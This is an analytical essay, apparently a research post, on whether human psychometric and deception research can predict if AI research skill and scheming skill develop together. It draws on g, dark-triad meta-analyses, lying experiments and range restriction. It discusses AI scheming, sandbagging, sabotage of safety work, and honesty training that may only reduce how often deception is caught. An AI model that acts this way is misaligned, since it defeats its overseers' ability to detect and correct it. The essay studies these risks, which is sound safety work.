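# The limits of inferring AI capability structure from human individual differences

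## The inference from human abilities to AI capabilities

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists have studied for more than a century. People also differ in how well they manipulate others, and that skill seems to be only loosely related to intellect. Either observation can serve as a hint about which abilities an artificial intelligence will acquire together, in this case AI research skill and scheming skill. AI research skill is the ability to carry out machine-learning research, which involves forming hypotheses, writing and running experiments, finding errors, and interpreting results. Scheming is an AI's covert pursuit of goals its developers do not intend, while it appears to cooperate. Scheming skill is a capability (what a system can do when it tries), so an AI can have it without a propensity to scheme (what it tends to do),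 just as a locksmith has a burglar's skills but usually no wish to use them.

A good deal of planning depends on whether an AI could do valuable research, including safety research, before it could scheme competently. Alignment research aims to get AI systems to pursue the goals people intend for them, and there may be more of it than human researchers can finish in time. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes using AI agents for a growing share of this work as a leading proposal for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. In the paper's example plan, developers build agents that can write code, run experiments and design evaluations, and then confirm that those agents are not scheming. In a 2025 talk at the AI company Anthropic, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written at length on scheming, called the safe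 automation of alignment research basically the key question for solving alignment.

If AI models become skilled at research well before they become skilled at scheming, there will be a period when they can do useful safety work but any attempt to deceive their overseers would be clumsy enough to catch. If the two skills arrive together, every model capable of helping with safety work will also be capable of sabotaging it. Researchers at Anthropic wrote on the company's Alignment Science Blog in 2025 that models able to automate much of AI research and development were plausibly a couple of years away, and concluded that sabotage and sandbagging (deliberately hiding ability) were worth addressing soon.

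Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) lists three ways to get safe research out of AI despite the possibility of scheming: the models turn out not to scheme, developers detect and prevent scheming, or developers extract good work even from scheming models by checking the output rigorously and closing off dangerous options. Scheming skill matters most for the third, because whether it could work depends on how good the models are at beating the checks. Carlsmith finds this approach frightening and would use it only as a stopgap. Even if models were much better at safety research than at scheming, some risk would remain, since Bowkis and colleagues argue that agents with no hidden aims could still produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments.

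People can draw on human abilities to support opposite predictions about whether an AI that is good at research will also be good at scheming. One argument is that because a brilliant scientist can be hopeless at office politics, research and manoeuvring are separate skills, and an AI could have one without the other. The opposite argument is based on the positive manifold, the finding that scores on different mental tests correlate positively across people. If mental abilities rise together, the argument goes, a machine clever enough for research will also be clever enough to scheme.

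### Correlation, factors and g

Both appeals rest on statistics simple enough to work through by hand. Here are invented scores for five people on four tests, each with an average of 8.

| Person | Arithmetic | Vocabulary | Shape puzzles | Bluffing game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Ben | 6 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Chloe | 8 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Dev | 10 | 8 | 12 | 4 |
| Eva | 12 | 12 | 10 | 12 |

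Take arithmetic and vocabulary. Ana is 4 below average on the one and 2 below on the other, and multiplying the two gaps gives 8. The same sum for the others gives 8, 0, 0 and 16. The average of the five products, 6.4, is the covariance. It is positive when people who are above average on one test tend to be above average on the other. Its size depends on the units of the tests, so statisticians divide it by the standard deviation of each test, a measure of how widely the scores spread (here about 2.83 for every column). The result is the correlation:

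$$r_{xy} = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(x,y)}{s_x s_y} = \frac{6.4}{2.83 \times 2.83} \approx 0.8$$

A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and a correlation of 0 means that a straight-line fit cannot use a person's score on one test to help predict their score on the other. Shape puzzles correlate at 0.6 with arithmetic and 0.5 with vocabulary. These three tests form a positive manifold because every pair correlates above zero. The bluffing game is outside the manifold because it correlates at 0 with arithmetic, 0.2 with vocabulary and −0.1 with shape puzzles.

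Dev, who ranks second at arithmetic and last at bluffing, is like the scientist who is hopeless at office politics. But Eva ranks first at both. A zero correlation between the two skills is compatible with both people, and it doesn't mean that good mathematicians are bad liars. One person like Dev is weak evidence even for a zero correlation. Arithmetic and vocabulary have a high correlation of 0.8, yet Dev still beats Chloe on one test and loses to her on the other. An anecdote about one person with uneven abilities is compatible with almost any correlation short of a perfect one.

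Factor analysis is a way to check whether a few unobserved quantities could account for a table of correlations. Suppose each person had one hidden score, and each test correlated with that score to some degree, called its loading. If the hidden score were all that the tests had in common, the correlation between any two tests would equal the product of their loadings. For arithmetic, vocabulary and shape puzzles, loadings of 0.98, 0.82 and 0.61 reproduce correlations of about 0.8 (0.98 × 0.82), 0.6 (0.98 × 0.61) and 0.5 (0.82 × 0.61). This fit is weak evidence for a single factor, because three loadings have only three correlations to match. With four tests, a single factor implies that $r_{13}r_{24} = r_{14}r_{23}$, which the data can contradict. Real test batteries were found to violate this equation early on, and psychologists added narrower factors beneath the general one.

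The general factor, written g, is the dimension that summarises the positive manifold. A related method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most from person to person and measures how much of the total variation it captures. The figure is about 76 per cent in the three-test example and typically 40 to 60 per cent for human test batteries, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026). Krakauer distinguishes psychometric g from psychological g. Psychometric g is the statistical regularity, and nobody seriously disputes that it exists. Psychological g would be a single mental capacity that causes the scores to correlate. Theorists have argued over it since the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed g in 1904, and several rival mechanisms generate the same correlations without it.

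None of these quantities can be calculated from one person's scores. Eva's four scores have no correlation with each other without other people's scores to compare them with. The same is true of a single AI model's scores. This is easy to miss because "general intelligence" has two meanings. In ordinary talk about AI, it means breadth, the number of different things a system can do. In psychometrics, as Krakauer stresses, it describes correlations between abilities.

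### The inference in steps

To get from a table of human scores to a forecast about AI, a person has to accept something like the following.

1. Across people, scores for research-like ability and scores for manipulation correlate, or fail to. A small or unreliable set of scores could give either result by accident.
2. The scores measure the skills in question. A questionnaire about willingness to manipulate, which is how psychologists usually assess the personality trait called Machiavellianism, does not measure success at it.
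3. The sample's correlation holds over the wider range of ability that matters. A sample of scientists leaves out most of that range, and its correlations will usually be smaller.
4. The correlation reflects how one mind is built. Good schooling could raise both scores without the skills having any mental process in common.
5. Training builds models alike, so that what holds skills together or apart in a human mind does the same in a model. A model has no genes or childhood, and its developers choose much of what it practises.

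The conclusion is then that research skill and scheming skill will rise together in AI systems, or that they will not, depending on the findings about humans in the first step.

The two appeals differ only in that first step, or in which human data they use there. Both need the other four steps equally. Someone who cites the positive manifold cannot dismiss the example of the awkward scientist on the ground that machines are nothing like people, because that objection would also rule out the manifold as evidence.

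Small doubts about each step also add up quickly. If someone is fairly confident in each of the last four steps, giving each a probability of 0.8 assuming the ones before it hold, the probability that all four hold is 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. The remaining 0.59 is the probability that the inference from the human data fails, not that its conclusion is false. If the inference fails, the two skills could still be tightly linked in AI or quite independent, and other evidence would be needed to find out which.

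### Correlated, sharing machinery, inseparable

Much of the inference's appeal comes from conflating three claims. The first is that two skills correlate, meaning that members of a population who have more of one tend to have more of the other. The second is that the skills share machinery, meaning that some of the same parts or processes within a single system do both jobs. The third is that nobody could build or change a system so that it has one skill without the other.

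A correlation between two abilities across people does not show that they share a mechanism. Households that own a piano are probably more likely to own a dishwasher, because both cost money, but the two have no parts in common. Abilities that do share a mechanism may also be uncorrelated. Chewing and speaking use the same jaw and tongue, yet nobody expects the best speakers to be the best chewers, because nearly everyone's jaw is good enough for both and the differences between people come from elsewhere. Correlations reflect only these differences. Adding ten points to everybody's arithmetic score in the table above would not change any correlation, so an ability that everyone has equally does not show up in the correlations, however much depends on it.

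Two skills can also share machinery and still be separable, meaning that one can improve or decline in a system without a matching change in the other. Playing the piano and typing both use the fingers, for example, but a person can practise one for years without much change in the other. The practical question is about this kind of separability.

One ability can also depend on another without the reverse being true. Long division requires subtraction, for example, but many children who can subtract cannot divide. Carlsmith expects that AI systems capable of causing humans to lose control would also be capable of alignment research at the level of top human experts, partly because a rogue AI would eventually have to ensure that its successors shared its goals. If he is right, an AI that could scheme successfully on the largest scale would also have this research skill, but an AI with the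 research skill would not necessarily be able to scheme that well. There would therefore probably be a period in which somebody had the research ability before anybody lost control. This is only modestly reassuring, since a model could sabotage a codebase long before it could take control from humans.

### Arguments in print

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, asks whether training will produce models that perform well in order to gain power later, a narrower definition of scheming than the one used here. He puts the probability at about 25 per cent for a certain kind of advanced, goal-directed model. His main question is about propensity, but he also compares what scheming requires with what useful work requires, rather than inferring this from human differences. A schemer needs situational awareness, an understanding that it is a model in training and of how that training works. He suggests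 it is less clear that coding needs this, and perhaps the same is true of some alignment work. He also thinks models with short-term goals could do much alignment research by running brief experiments, looking for bugs in a codebase or writing papers under supervision.

Carlsmith's extreme case is AlphaStar, a system trained to play the strategy game StarCraft. It adapts its play flexibly enough to win, so in some sense it pursues a goal, but scheming would require it to be far more goal-directed than StarCraft does. Science may similarly require less general planning than scheming, though more than a game. Carlsmith offers this only as a possibility, and he regards situational awareness as a strong default unless developers work to prevent it. These considerations apply to skill as well as motive, since a model that doesn't know it is being overseen can hardly be good at fooling its overseers.

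Carlsmith reports hearing an opposing view, which he does not endorse, that any AI doing serious science at the level of top humans would scheme by default. He calls this "If science then scheming". One argument for it is that such science requires a situationally aware planner with long-term goals, and that planners like that scheme. He replies that the components of dangerous agency need not come as a "monolithic bundle", and notes that the view implies strong predictions about which science non-scheming systems will be unable to do. He concedes, however, that alignment research may require a model to think about topics useful for scheming, such as human psychology, game theory and computer security, while a narrower science would not. So whether an AI can do research without scheming may depend on the kind of research, and safety research could be among the less favourable kinds.

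These arguments are all based on what the work demands. Whether they hold depends on facts about tasks and training, and human test scores would not strengthen or weaken them much.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The paper bases its measure on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a hierarchy of human abilities that psychologists derived mainly from a century of factor analysis of human data. It adapts the theory into ten broad abilities, including general knowledge, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning and long-term memory storage, and weights each at 10 per cent of a total score. GPT-4, from 2023, scores 27 per cent and GPT-5, from 2025, scores 57 per cent.

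Hendrycks and colleagues apply ability categories derived from differences between people to AI, which is close to the last step of the inference. They do not conclude that abilities must rise together in AI, and their results count against that conclusion. GPT-5 earns the full 10 points for mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories, a profile they call "jagged" and one that would indicate a neurological disorder in a person. They do describe the ten abilities as deeply interdependent, but their argument is again based on what tasks require. Advanced mathematics requires reasoning as well as mathematical knowledge, and questions about what other people believe require reasoning and general knowledge.

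Scheming is not among the ten abilities, but some plausible ingredients of it are covered. Planning and theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know and want, are both grouped under on-the-spot reasoning, along with the deduction and induction that a researcher needs. This grouping reflects how a taxonomy of human abilities organizes tests, so it is not evidence that research and scheming draw on one faculty. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that validating the theory on humans cannot establish whether a test item adapted from humans measures the same property in a machine.

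## Skill and willingness in measures of human manipulation

A good deal of data supports the belief that manipulation has little to do with intellect. Most of it comes from research on the "dark triad", three personality traits that psychologists study together. These are Machiavellianism (the closest of the three to scheming), narcissism (a sense of superiority and a wish to dominate) and psychopathy (callousness and superficial charm, often with impulsive rule-breaking).

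Psychologists have proposed two opposing hypotheses about how these traits relate to intelligence. The "evil genius" hypothesis is that highly intelligent people are more likely to have them, perhaps because they can treat others badly with fewer consequences. This predicts a positive correlation. The "compensatory" hypothesis predicts a negative correlation, because it holds that people of lower ability turn to manipulation when they cannot get what they want by socially accepted means. Both could be true of different people, in which case the effects would partly cancel.

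### Intelligence and Machiavellianism

*A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad-Intelligence Connection* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2013) pooled 48 independent samples with 10,313 people. The average correlations between general mental ability and the three Dark Triad traits were between −0.05 and 0.03, and none was statistically significant, so neither hypothesis was supported.

The results varied between samples, though, and for every trait more than a quarter of that variation (I²) was beyond what chance would produce. Some of it had to do with who took part. The correlation between Machiavellianism and intelligence was 0.079 among students and −0.043 among other adults. Even the student figure is tiny. Squaring it gives the share of variation that the two measures have in common, which is about 0.6 per cent. O'Boyle and colleagues also left out prisoners and psychiatric patients,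 and such exclusions can change a correlation.

Michels (2022), in *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, analysed 143 studies, but only 15 of the 222 correlations concern Machiavellianism, while 192 concern psychopathy. Those 15 come from 1,901 people and average 0.0238, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.0216 to 0.0691. Because 15 studies are too few to estimate I² well, Michels does not interpret it for Machiavellianism and used a method that restricts the conclusion to the studies he pooled. The two meta-analyses are not fully independent, because Michels searched the reference list of the earlier one for material and they probably share some studies.

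One might worry that poor tests hid a real relationship. Random error in a test weakens its correlation with everything else, and a standard formula estimates by how much:

$$r_{\text{true}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{R_x R_y}}$$

Here $R_x$ and $R_y$ are the reliabilities of the two tests, meaning the share of variation in scores that is not random error. Michels accepted only studies in which both reliabilities were at least 0.60. If every study had been at that minimum, the correction would raise his estimate from 0.02 to 0.04 and the top of the interval from 0.07 to about 0.12. So noisy tests do not explain the result. What the Machiavellianism questionnaires measure has almost no linear relationship with intelligence in the people studied.

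The much larger body of research on psychopathy has found a similar pattern. Psychopathy had a slight negative correlation with intelligence overall (−0.075), which came from impulsiveness and criminality. The component that covers superficial charm and manipulating others was unrelated to intelligence.

Emotional intelligence, the ability to recognise and manage emotions in oneself and others, gives a clearer result. A person who reads others well should have an advantage in manipulating them, which has worried some researchers. *The relationship between emotional intelligence and the dark triad personality traits* (Miao, Humphrey and colleagues, 2018) combined 13 samples with 4,748 people and found a correlation of −0.29 between emotional intelligence and Machiavellianism, after correcting for measurement error. The correlation was −0.31 for emotional intelligence tests with right and wrong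 answers and −0.27 for those in which people describe themselves. It was −0.37 when Machiavellianism was measured with the MACH-IV, the standard questionnaire, and −0.22 with the Dirty Dozen, a very short scale. Sampling error and other statistical artefacts explained only 31 per cent of the variation between samples, so −0.29 is an average over relationships of rather different strengths.

Skill with emotions may still be useful to a manipulator, despite the negative correlation between emotional intelligence and Machiavellianism. Miao and colleagues treat empathy as a core part of emotional intelligence, and a test that gives credit for concern about other people will tend to correlate negatively with an inclination to exploit them, almost by definition. Tests with correct answers are less open to this problem, but their makers also build in empathy. If reading emotions is part of skilled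 manipulation, then people with high Machiavellianism scores tend to be worse than other people at that part.

### Attitudes are not abilities

Machiavellianism questionnaires ask about willingness to manipulate people, not success at it. A typical item is a cynical maxim, such as that the best way to handle people is to tell them what they want to hear, and respondents mark how far they agree. A high score means that someone has a low opinion of human nature and approves of manipulation or admits to it.

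The near-zero correlations therefore concern disposition. They show that intelligent people are about as likely as others to approve of manipulation, but not whether intelligent people would manipulate better if they tried. Michels also distinguishes trying to manipulate people in complicated ways from being able to, and he knows of no convincing evidence that high scorers behave in the careful, planned way that the trait's name suggests. He rejects the question of how people with dark traits do it so well without being cleverer, because he sees no good evidence that they manipulate others well.

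Skill can also distort answers to the questionnaires. *Are Intelligent People Better Liars?* (Sarzyńska-Wawer, Hanusz et al., 2023) cites earlier research in which more intelligent people were better at faking a personality questionnaire to suit an employer. An intelligent Machiavellian who wanted to look decent could presumably do the same with the MACH-IV. If many did, the measured correlation between intelligence and Machiavellianism would be lower than the real one. The effect is probably small in anonymous research, where participants gain little by lying, but it would matter more if something depended on the score.

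So someone who cites these meta-analyses to argue that an AI could be brilliant at research but poor at scheming is mistaking a measure of willingness to manipulate for a measure of skill at it.

### Studies in which people lie

Measuring the skill takes more work, because one person has to lie while others try to detect it. *Good Liars Are Neither 'Dark' Nor Self-Deceptive* (Wright, Berry and colleagues, 2015) tested 75 adults in groups of five. Participants first filled in a survey of their opinions on topics such as nuclear power. Each group then sat in a circle and took turns speaking for 20 to 30 seconds on a topic. A tablet told the speaker whether to give their real opinion or the opposite one, and the other four judged whether the speaker was lying. Each person spoke truthfully eight times and lied eight times, and the people best at lying and at detecting lies could win £50.

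The judges were right 51.5 per cent of the time, no better than guessing, but individuals still differed. Wright and colleagues gave each speaker a detectability score, which compares how often judges called that person's lies false with how often they called their truths false. People whose lies were harder to detect were also better at detecting the lies of others (a correlation of 0.47), so the scores were not pure noise.

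Machiavellianism was not clearly related to success at lying. The correlation was 0.10, but with 75 people the 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.13 to 0.32, which is compatible with no advantage or a moderate one. Among earlier experiments, one found that high scorers lied more convincingly, but five later attempts did not, and a meta-analysis that Wright and colleagues cite found no evidence that Machiavellians deceive better. Michels reaches a similar judgement in his doctoral dissertation, *Die dunkle Triade der Persönlichkeit* (2021), which brings together seven studies, including one on the ability to lie. He describes the links between the dark triad and various abilities and kinds of success as mostly weak and slightly negative.

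Sarzyńska-Wawer and colleagues tested 400 Polish adults in the largest of these experiments on intelligence and skill at lying. Each person gave two spoken and two written statements on divisive subjects such as compulsory vaccination or whether God exists. In each pair, one statement was sincere and the other argued for a view the person rejected. Three people then read each statement, using transcripts of the spoken ones, and judged whether it was true. Each lie was scored from 0 to 3 by the number of readers who believed it.

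People who did better at Raven's matrices, an abstract reasoning test based on completing visual patterns, told more believable spoken lies. The relationship was weak. Reasoning scores explained about 3 per cent of the variation, a correlation of roughly 0.17, and measures of working memory, verbal fluency and task switching added nothing significant. Reasoning scores did not significantly predict how believable written lies were. Sarzyńska-Wawer and colleagues suggest that intelligence matters more when people have to lie on the spot than when they have time to edit. This is plausible, but the estimated effects were 0.05 for spoken lies and 0.03 for written ones, each with a standard error of 0.02, so the difference could easily be chance.

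The paper also describes an earlier, smaller experiment in which 55 people each told three stories about their lives, one of them invented, and raters tried to identify the invented one. It found no relationship between lying ability and intelligence. This is only weak evidence against the larger study's result, because an experiment with 55 people would miss a true correlation of 0.17 about three times out of four.

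The true relationship may also be stronger than 0.17, because one lie judged by three strangers is a very rough measure of how well a person lies. Suppose, as a guess for illustration, that only 30 per cent of the variation in such scores reflected lasting differences between people. By the formula above, and ignoring error in the reasoning test, the correlation with the underlying skill would be 0.17/√0.3, or about 0.31. That would still be weak, but higher than the near-zero correlations from the questionnaires.

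### Ability and willingness to bullshit

Unlike the other researchers, Turpin, Kara-Yakoubian and colleagues (2021), in *Bullshit Ability as an Honest Signal of Intelligence*, measured intelligence, skill and willingness in the same people and scored skill and willingness separately. They use "bullshit" to mean talk meant to impress, without regard for whether it is true. They ran two studies, with 483 undergraduates in one and 534 in the other.

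Dolan (2021), in *New psychology research indicates that bullshitting is sign of intelligence*, describes the procedure. Participants rated how well they knew ten concepts, from never having heard of them to understanding them well. Six were real, such as general relativity. The researchers had invented the other four ("subjunctive scaling", "declarative fraction", "genetic autonomy" and "neural acceptance"). Participants who claimed more knowledge of the fake concepts scored higher for willingness. Some participants then wrote the most convincing explanation they could of each concept, and were told to make something up where necessary and not to worry about the truth. Other participants rated how accurate and satisfying the explanations of the fake concepts were, and each writer's ability score came from these ratings. Everyone also took a vocabulary test and a version of Raven's matrices.

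People who were better at bullshitting tended to score higher on both intelligence tests, while those more willing to bullshit tended to score lower on both. Turpin and colleagues call the link between ability and intelligence modest. The Oikofuge's blog post *More About Bullshit*, which summarizes the correlations, reports that ability and willingness were uncorrelated. In the second study, raters also judged the better bullshitters to be more intelligent.

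Kara-Yakoubian suggested to Dolan that intelligent people hold back because they are better at working out what others are thinking, and so can tell when bullshit will fail. If that is right, low willingness in this experiment resulted partly from skill, and someone very good at deception might rarely deceive because they do it only when they expect it to work.

The negative correlation between intelligence and willingness may arise because the willingness score measures willingness poorly. The blog post *Bullshitting as a signal of intelligence* (2021) raises the possibility that less intelligent people are more likely to claim knowledge they lack on a survey. They might do so without any wish to impress. "Genetic autonomy" sounds like a biology term, and a student could honestly believe they had seen it before. Others may have ticked boxes carelessly. Nobody stood to gain anything by claiming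 to understand declarative fractions, whereas people who bullshit in ordinary life usually want something from the listener. The negative correlation therefore deserves less trust than the positive one between intelligence and ability.

The ability score also has problems, though milder ones. Raters probably gave credit for good prose, which would favour people with large vocabularies and could explain part of the correlation with the vocabulary test. It explains the correlation with visual puzzles less easily. Inventing a definition for a reader who has no reason to be suspicious is also a small part of what a schemer has to do, which includes keeping a false story consistent for a long time in front of people who may be checking it.

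The design still has an important strength. Turpin and colleagues told participants to make things up, so even the reluctant ones had to produce bullshit, and a person's scruples had much less influence on their ability score.

### How a mixed measure hides a relationship

Most everyday evidence about manipulation does not separate skill from willingness. Someone's reputation for being manipulative depends on both how well they manipulate and how often they try. A brilliant scientist who does badly at office politics may not be trying. O'Boyle and colleagues recommend replacing self-descriptions with ratings by people who know the person. This would deal with respondents who flatter themselves, but acquaintances can only judge manipulation that took place and that they noticed, so their ratings would still mix skill with willingness.

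An invented example shows how much damage the mixing can do. Suppose that across people, skill at manipulation correlates 0.5 with intelligence, that willingness to manipulate correlates −0.3 with intelligence, and that skill and willingness do not correlate with each other. This is the pattern of signs that Turpin and colleagues found, with round numbers put in. Now put skill and willingness on the same scale, so that each has a standard deviation of 1, and add them up into a single score for "manipulativeness". Writing $S$ for skill, $W$ for willingness and $I$ for intelligence, the correlation of the total with intelligence is

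$$r = \frac{r_{SI} + r_{WI}}{\sqrt{2 + 2r_{SW}}} = \frac{0.5 - 0.3}{\sqrt{2 + 0}} \approx 0.14$$

The numerator adds the two correlations with intelligence, which have opposite signs. The denominator is the standard deviation of the total. In this example, intelligence shares a quarter of the variation in skill (0.5²) but only 2 per cent of the variation in the total (0.14²). A researcher who had only the total might conclude that manipulation has almost nothing to do with intellect.

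Equal weights were an arbitrary choice, and other weights give other answers from the same people.

| Weight on skill | Weight on willingness | Correlation of the total with intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 3 | −0.13 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.30 |

For the same people, a measure that mostly reflects willingness could support the compensatory hypothesis, while one that mostly reflects skill could support the evil genius hypothesis. The measure's correlation with intelligence is zero when willingness has five-thirds the weight of skill. Nobody knows the real weights in a reputation or a colleague's rating, so a weak correlation between intelligence and either is very hard to interpret. The Machiavellianism questionnaires belong near the bottom of the table, since they cover attitudes and reported habits and test little or no skill.

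### Does willingness build skill?

One may object that willingness eventually leads to skill, because a person who sees nothing wrong with lying will lie more often and get better with practice. If so, a measure of willingness would also indirectly measure skill, and we could infer more from the questionnaire results than I have allowed.

Wright and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind. Besides Machiavellianism, they measured how acceptable people find lying to reach personal goals, and those who found it more acceptable told lies that were harder to detect. The correlation was 0.245, with a 95 per cent interval from about 0.02 to 0.45. This is suggestive at best, because they tested 20 correlations between five personality measures and four performance measures. Two were significant at the usual threshold, and one would be expected by chance.

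Machiavellians showed no clear advantage in lying skill, but this is only weak evidence against the practice explanation. They report telling more lies in diary studies, so practice should have made them better liars, but the predicted advantage is very small. In the same data, Machiavellianism correlates 0.384 with finding lies acceptable, which correlates 0.245 with skill. If Machiavellianism affected skill only by that route, its correlation with skill would be 0.384 × 0.245, or about 0.09, and the observed figure was 0.10. Researchers would need nearly 800 participants for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation that small.

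The absence of a correlation between ability and willingness in the bullshit studies looks like stronger counter-evidence, but it is less decisive than it seems. Intelligence went with more ability and less willingness, and by itself this would make the two correlate negatively. In the invented example, the expected value is 0.5 × (−0.3), or −0.15. If the actual correlation is zero, something must be pushing the other way. The correlation among people of equal intelligence is

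$$r_{SW \cdot I} = \frac{0 - (0.5)(-0.3)}{\sqrt{(1 - 0.5^2)(1 - 0.3^2)}} \approx 0.18$$

so the more willing people would be slightly more skilled than others who are equally intelligent, as the practice explanation predicts. The real correlations with intelligence may well be smaller than the invented ones, and the hidden link would then be smaller too.

Even a strong correlation between willingness to lie and skill at lying would not show which causes the other, because people who find that their lies work may come to think lying acceptable. Randomly assigning people to practise lying, and testing them before and after, would separate the two explanations. On present evidence, willingness may build some skill in people, but too little for a questionnaire about attitudes to replace a test of ability.

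### A model trained to be honest

Developers can train a model towards honesty by rewarding truthful answers and penalising the deceptive ones they catch. If the training works as intended, the model becomes less willing to deceive. It does not follow that the model becomes less able to, and this conclusion does not depend on any analogy with students inventing definitions. It comes from the way overseers count deception:

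$$\text{detected deceptions} = \text{opportunities} \times P(\text{tries}) \times P(\text{caught} \mid \text{tries})$$

Over 10,000 conversations, a clumsy model that tries to deceive in 10 and gets caught in 9 produces 9 detected deceptions. A skilled model that tries in 100 and gets caught in 9 produces the same number, but another 91 deceptions go unnoticed. A model that never tries produces none, whatever its skill. If the number of detected deceptions falls after honesty training, the model may be trying less often or getting caught less often, and training that penalises only the lies developers detect could cause either.

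A model can learn a good deal about deception without deceiving anyone, so the practice argument is only somewhat reassuring, even though a model that has stopped lying no longer gets practice at it. Its training text probably includes novels, fraud cases and accounts of negotiations, and much of its ordinary work involves tracking what a reader knows and keeping a long argument consistent, both of which a schemer would need to do.

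Turpin and colleagues could score people's ability to make things up because they told participants to do so. The equivalent for a model is an instruction to deceive a particular monitor, with enough elicitation (prompting, tools or training that bring out its full ability) that a poor performance is evidence of low ability.

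## Range restriction and selected samples

Even an excellent test of skill can give a misleading correlation if the people who take it are too alike. Almost everyone who works in a physics department did well at school, so physicists differ little in reasoning ability, and small differences cannot predict much. Psychologists use the term range restriction when a correlation changes, and usually falls, because a sample varies less than the population of interest. Range restriction can make the third step of the inference from humans to AI fail, because that step assumes that a sample's correlation holds over the range of ability that matters.

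### How far a correlation falls

Suppose that reasoning ability $x$ and skill at persuasion $y$ correlate at $r$ in the whole population, and put both on a scale with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The best straight-line prediction of a person's persuasion score is then $rx$, and the actual score misses it by some amount $e$:

$$y = rx + e$$

Variance is the square of the standard deviation. The scores $y$ have a variance of 1 and the predictions have a variance of $r^2$, so the prediction errors have a variance of $1 - r^2$.

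Now keep only some of these people, using $x$ alone to choose them, so that the standard deviation of $x$ falls from 1 to $k$. The line stays where it was and people are scattered around it as widely as before, but they cover less of its length. The covariance of $x$ and $y$ falls from $r$ to $rk^2$, and the variance of $y$ falls from 1 to $r^2k^2 + 1 - r^2$. Dividing the new covariance by the two new standard deviations gives the restricted correlation:

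$$r' = \frac{rk^2}{k\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2k^2}} = \frac{rk}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2k^2}}$$

If $r$ is 0.6 and $k$ is 0.4, the correlation in the selected sample is 0.24/√0.6976, or about 0.29. The variance the two scores share falls from 36 to about 8 per cent. A $k$ of 0.4 is severe but plausible. If scores follow a bell curve, the standard deviation among the top 10 per cent of people is about 0.41 times that of the whole population.

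In both groups, one extra point of reasoning goes with an extra 0.6 points of persuasion on average, so the slope of the line has not changed. The correlation fell because the scatter around the line is now large compared with the differences in reasoning.

Running the formula backwards estimates the correlation in the full population from the one in the sample:

$$r = \frac{r'/k}{\sqrt{1 - r'^2 + r'^2/k^2}}$$

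The standard correction for range restriction gives 0.6 for inputs of 0.29 and 0.4. The statistical software help page *Correct correlations for restriction of range* (R Documentation) lists this correction as Thorndike Case 2.

The derivation relied on three assumptions. The relation had to be a straight line, so that the slope was the same among the selected people as among everyone else. The scatter had to be constant, so that selection did not change the variance of the misses. And the selection had to use $x$ alone, because choosing people partly for their persuasion scores would move the line. Gross (1982), in *Relaxing the Assumptions Underlying Corrections for Restriction of Range*, showed that the formula can still be exact without the first two assumptions, for some curved relations with uneven scatter. But someone who has only the selected sample cannot check what happens outside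 it.

The correction also needs a value for $k$, which researchers often have to guess. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, build on their earlier finding that meta-analyses of hiring tests had applied these corrections wrongly, and their revised estimates often differ a good deal from the old ones. One issue is how much less scores vary among workers than among applicants. According to a reply, *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, they hold that $k$ is usually 0.9 or higher when employers selected people on something other than the test. A $k$ of 0.9 would raise an observed correlation of 0.3 only to 0.33, whereas a $k$ of 0.6 would raise it to 0.46.

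### Selection on a sum

Selection on a combination of two abilities does something stranger, because it can create a correlation between abilities that are unrelated. Let $B$ be scientific brilliance and $P$ political skill, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and suppose they are unrelated in the population. Consider the sum $B + P$ and the difference $B - P$. Each has a variance of 2. The covariance of $B$ and $P$ is a quarter of the variance of the sum minus the variance of the difference, and when the sum and the difference are unrelated, the variance of each ability is a quarter of the two added together. So

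$$r_{BP} = \frac{\mathrm{var}(B+P) - \mathrm{var}(B-P)}{\mathrm{var}(B+P) + \mathrm{var}(B-P)}$$

In the whole population this is (2 − 2)/(2 + 2), or 0. Now take the 10 per cent of people with the highest sums. With bell-curve scores, the variance of the sum falls to 16.9 per cent of what it was, from 2 to about 0.34, while the variance of the difference stays at 2. The correlation becomes

$$r_{BP} = \frac{0.34 - 2}{0.34 + 2} \approx -0.71$$

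Among the selected people, the more brilliant tend strongly to be worse at politics, because someone with a low score on one ability can only reach a high total with a very high score on the other. Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox, after Joseph Berkson, who described a version of it in hospital patients in 1946. Even abilities that are positively correlated in the population can be negatively correlated in the selected group. If brilliance and political skill correlated at 0.5 in the population, the variances of their sum and difference before selection would be 3 and 1, and the correlation in the top 10 per cent would be about −0.33.

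The size of the effect depends heavily on the selection rule. Sackett, Lievens and colleagues (2007), in *A cautionary note on the effects of range restriction on predictor intercorrelations*, simulated 1,000 people with two abilities, A and B, that correlated at 0.5, then kept the top half by various rules. In the table, C is a third ability that correlates at 0.5 with both A and B, and D is a fourth that correlates with neither.

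| Rule for keeping half the people | Correlation of A and B among those kept |
|---|---|
| Highest on C | 0.42 |
| Minimum score on A, then on B | 0.35 |
| Highest on A | 0.33 |
| Highest on 10A + B | 0.25 |
| Highest on A + B + D | 0.20 |
| Highest on 3A + B | 0.13 |
| Highest on A + B | 0.05 |

Selecting people on an equal-weight sum of two abilities distorts the correlation between them the most. Setting a separate minimum score for each ability distorts it much less, because strength in one cannot make up for weakness in the other.

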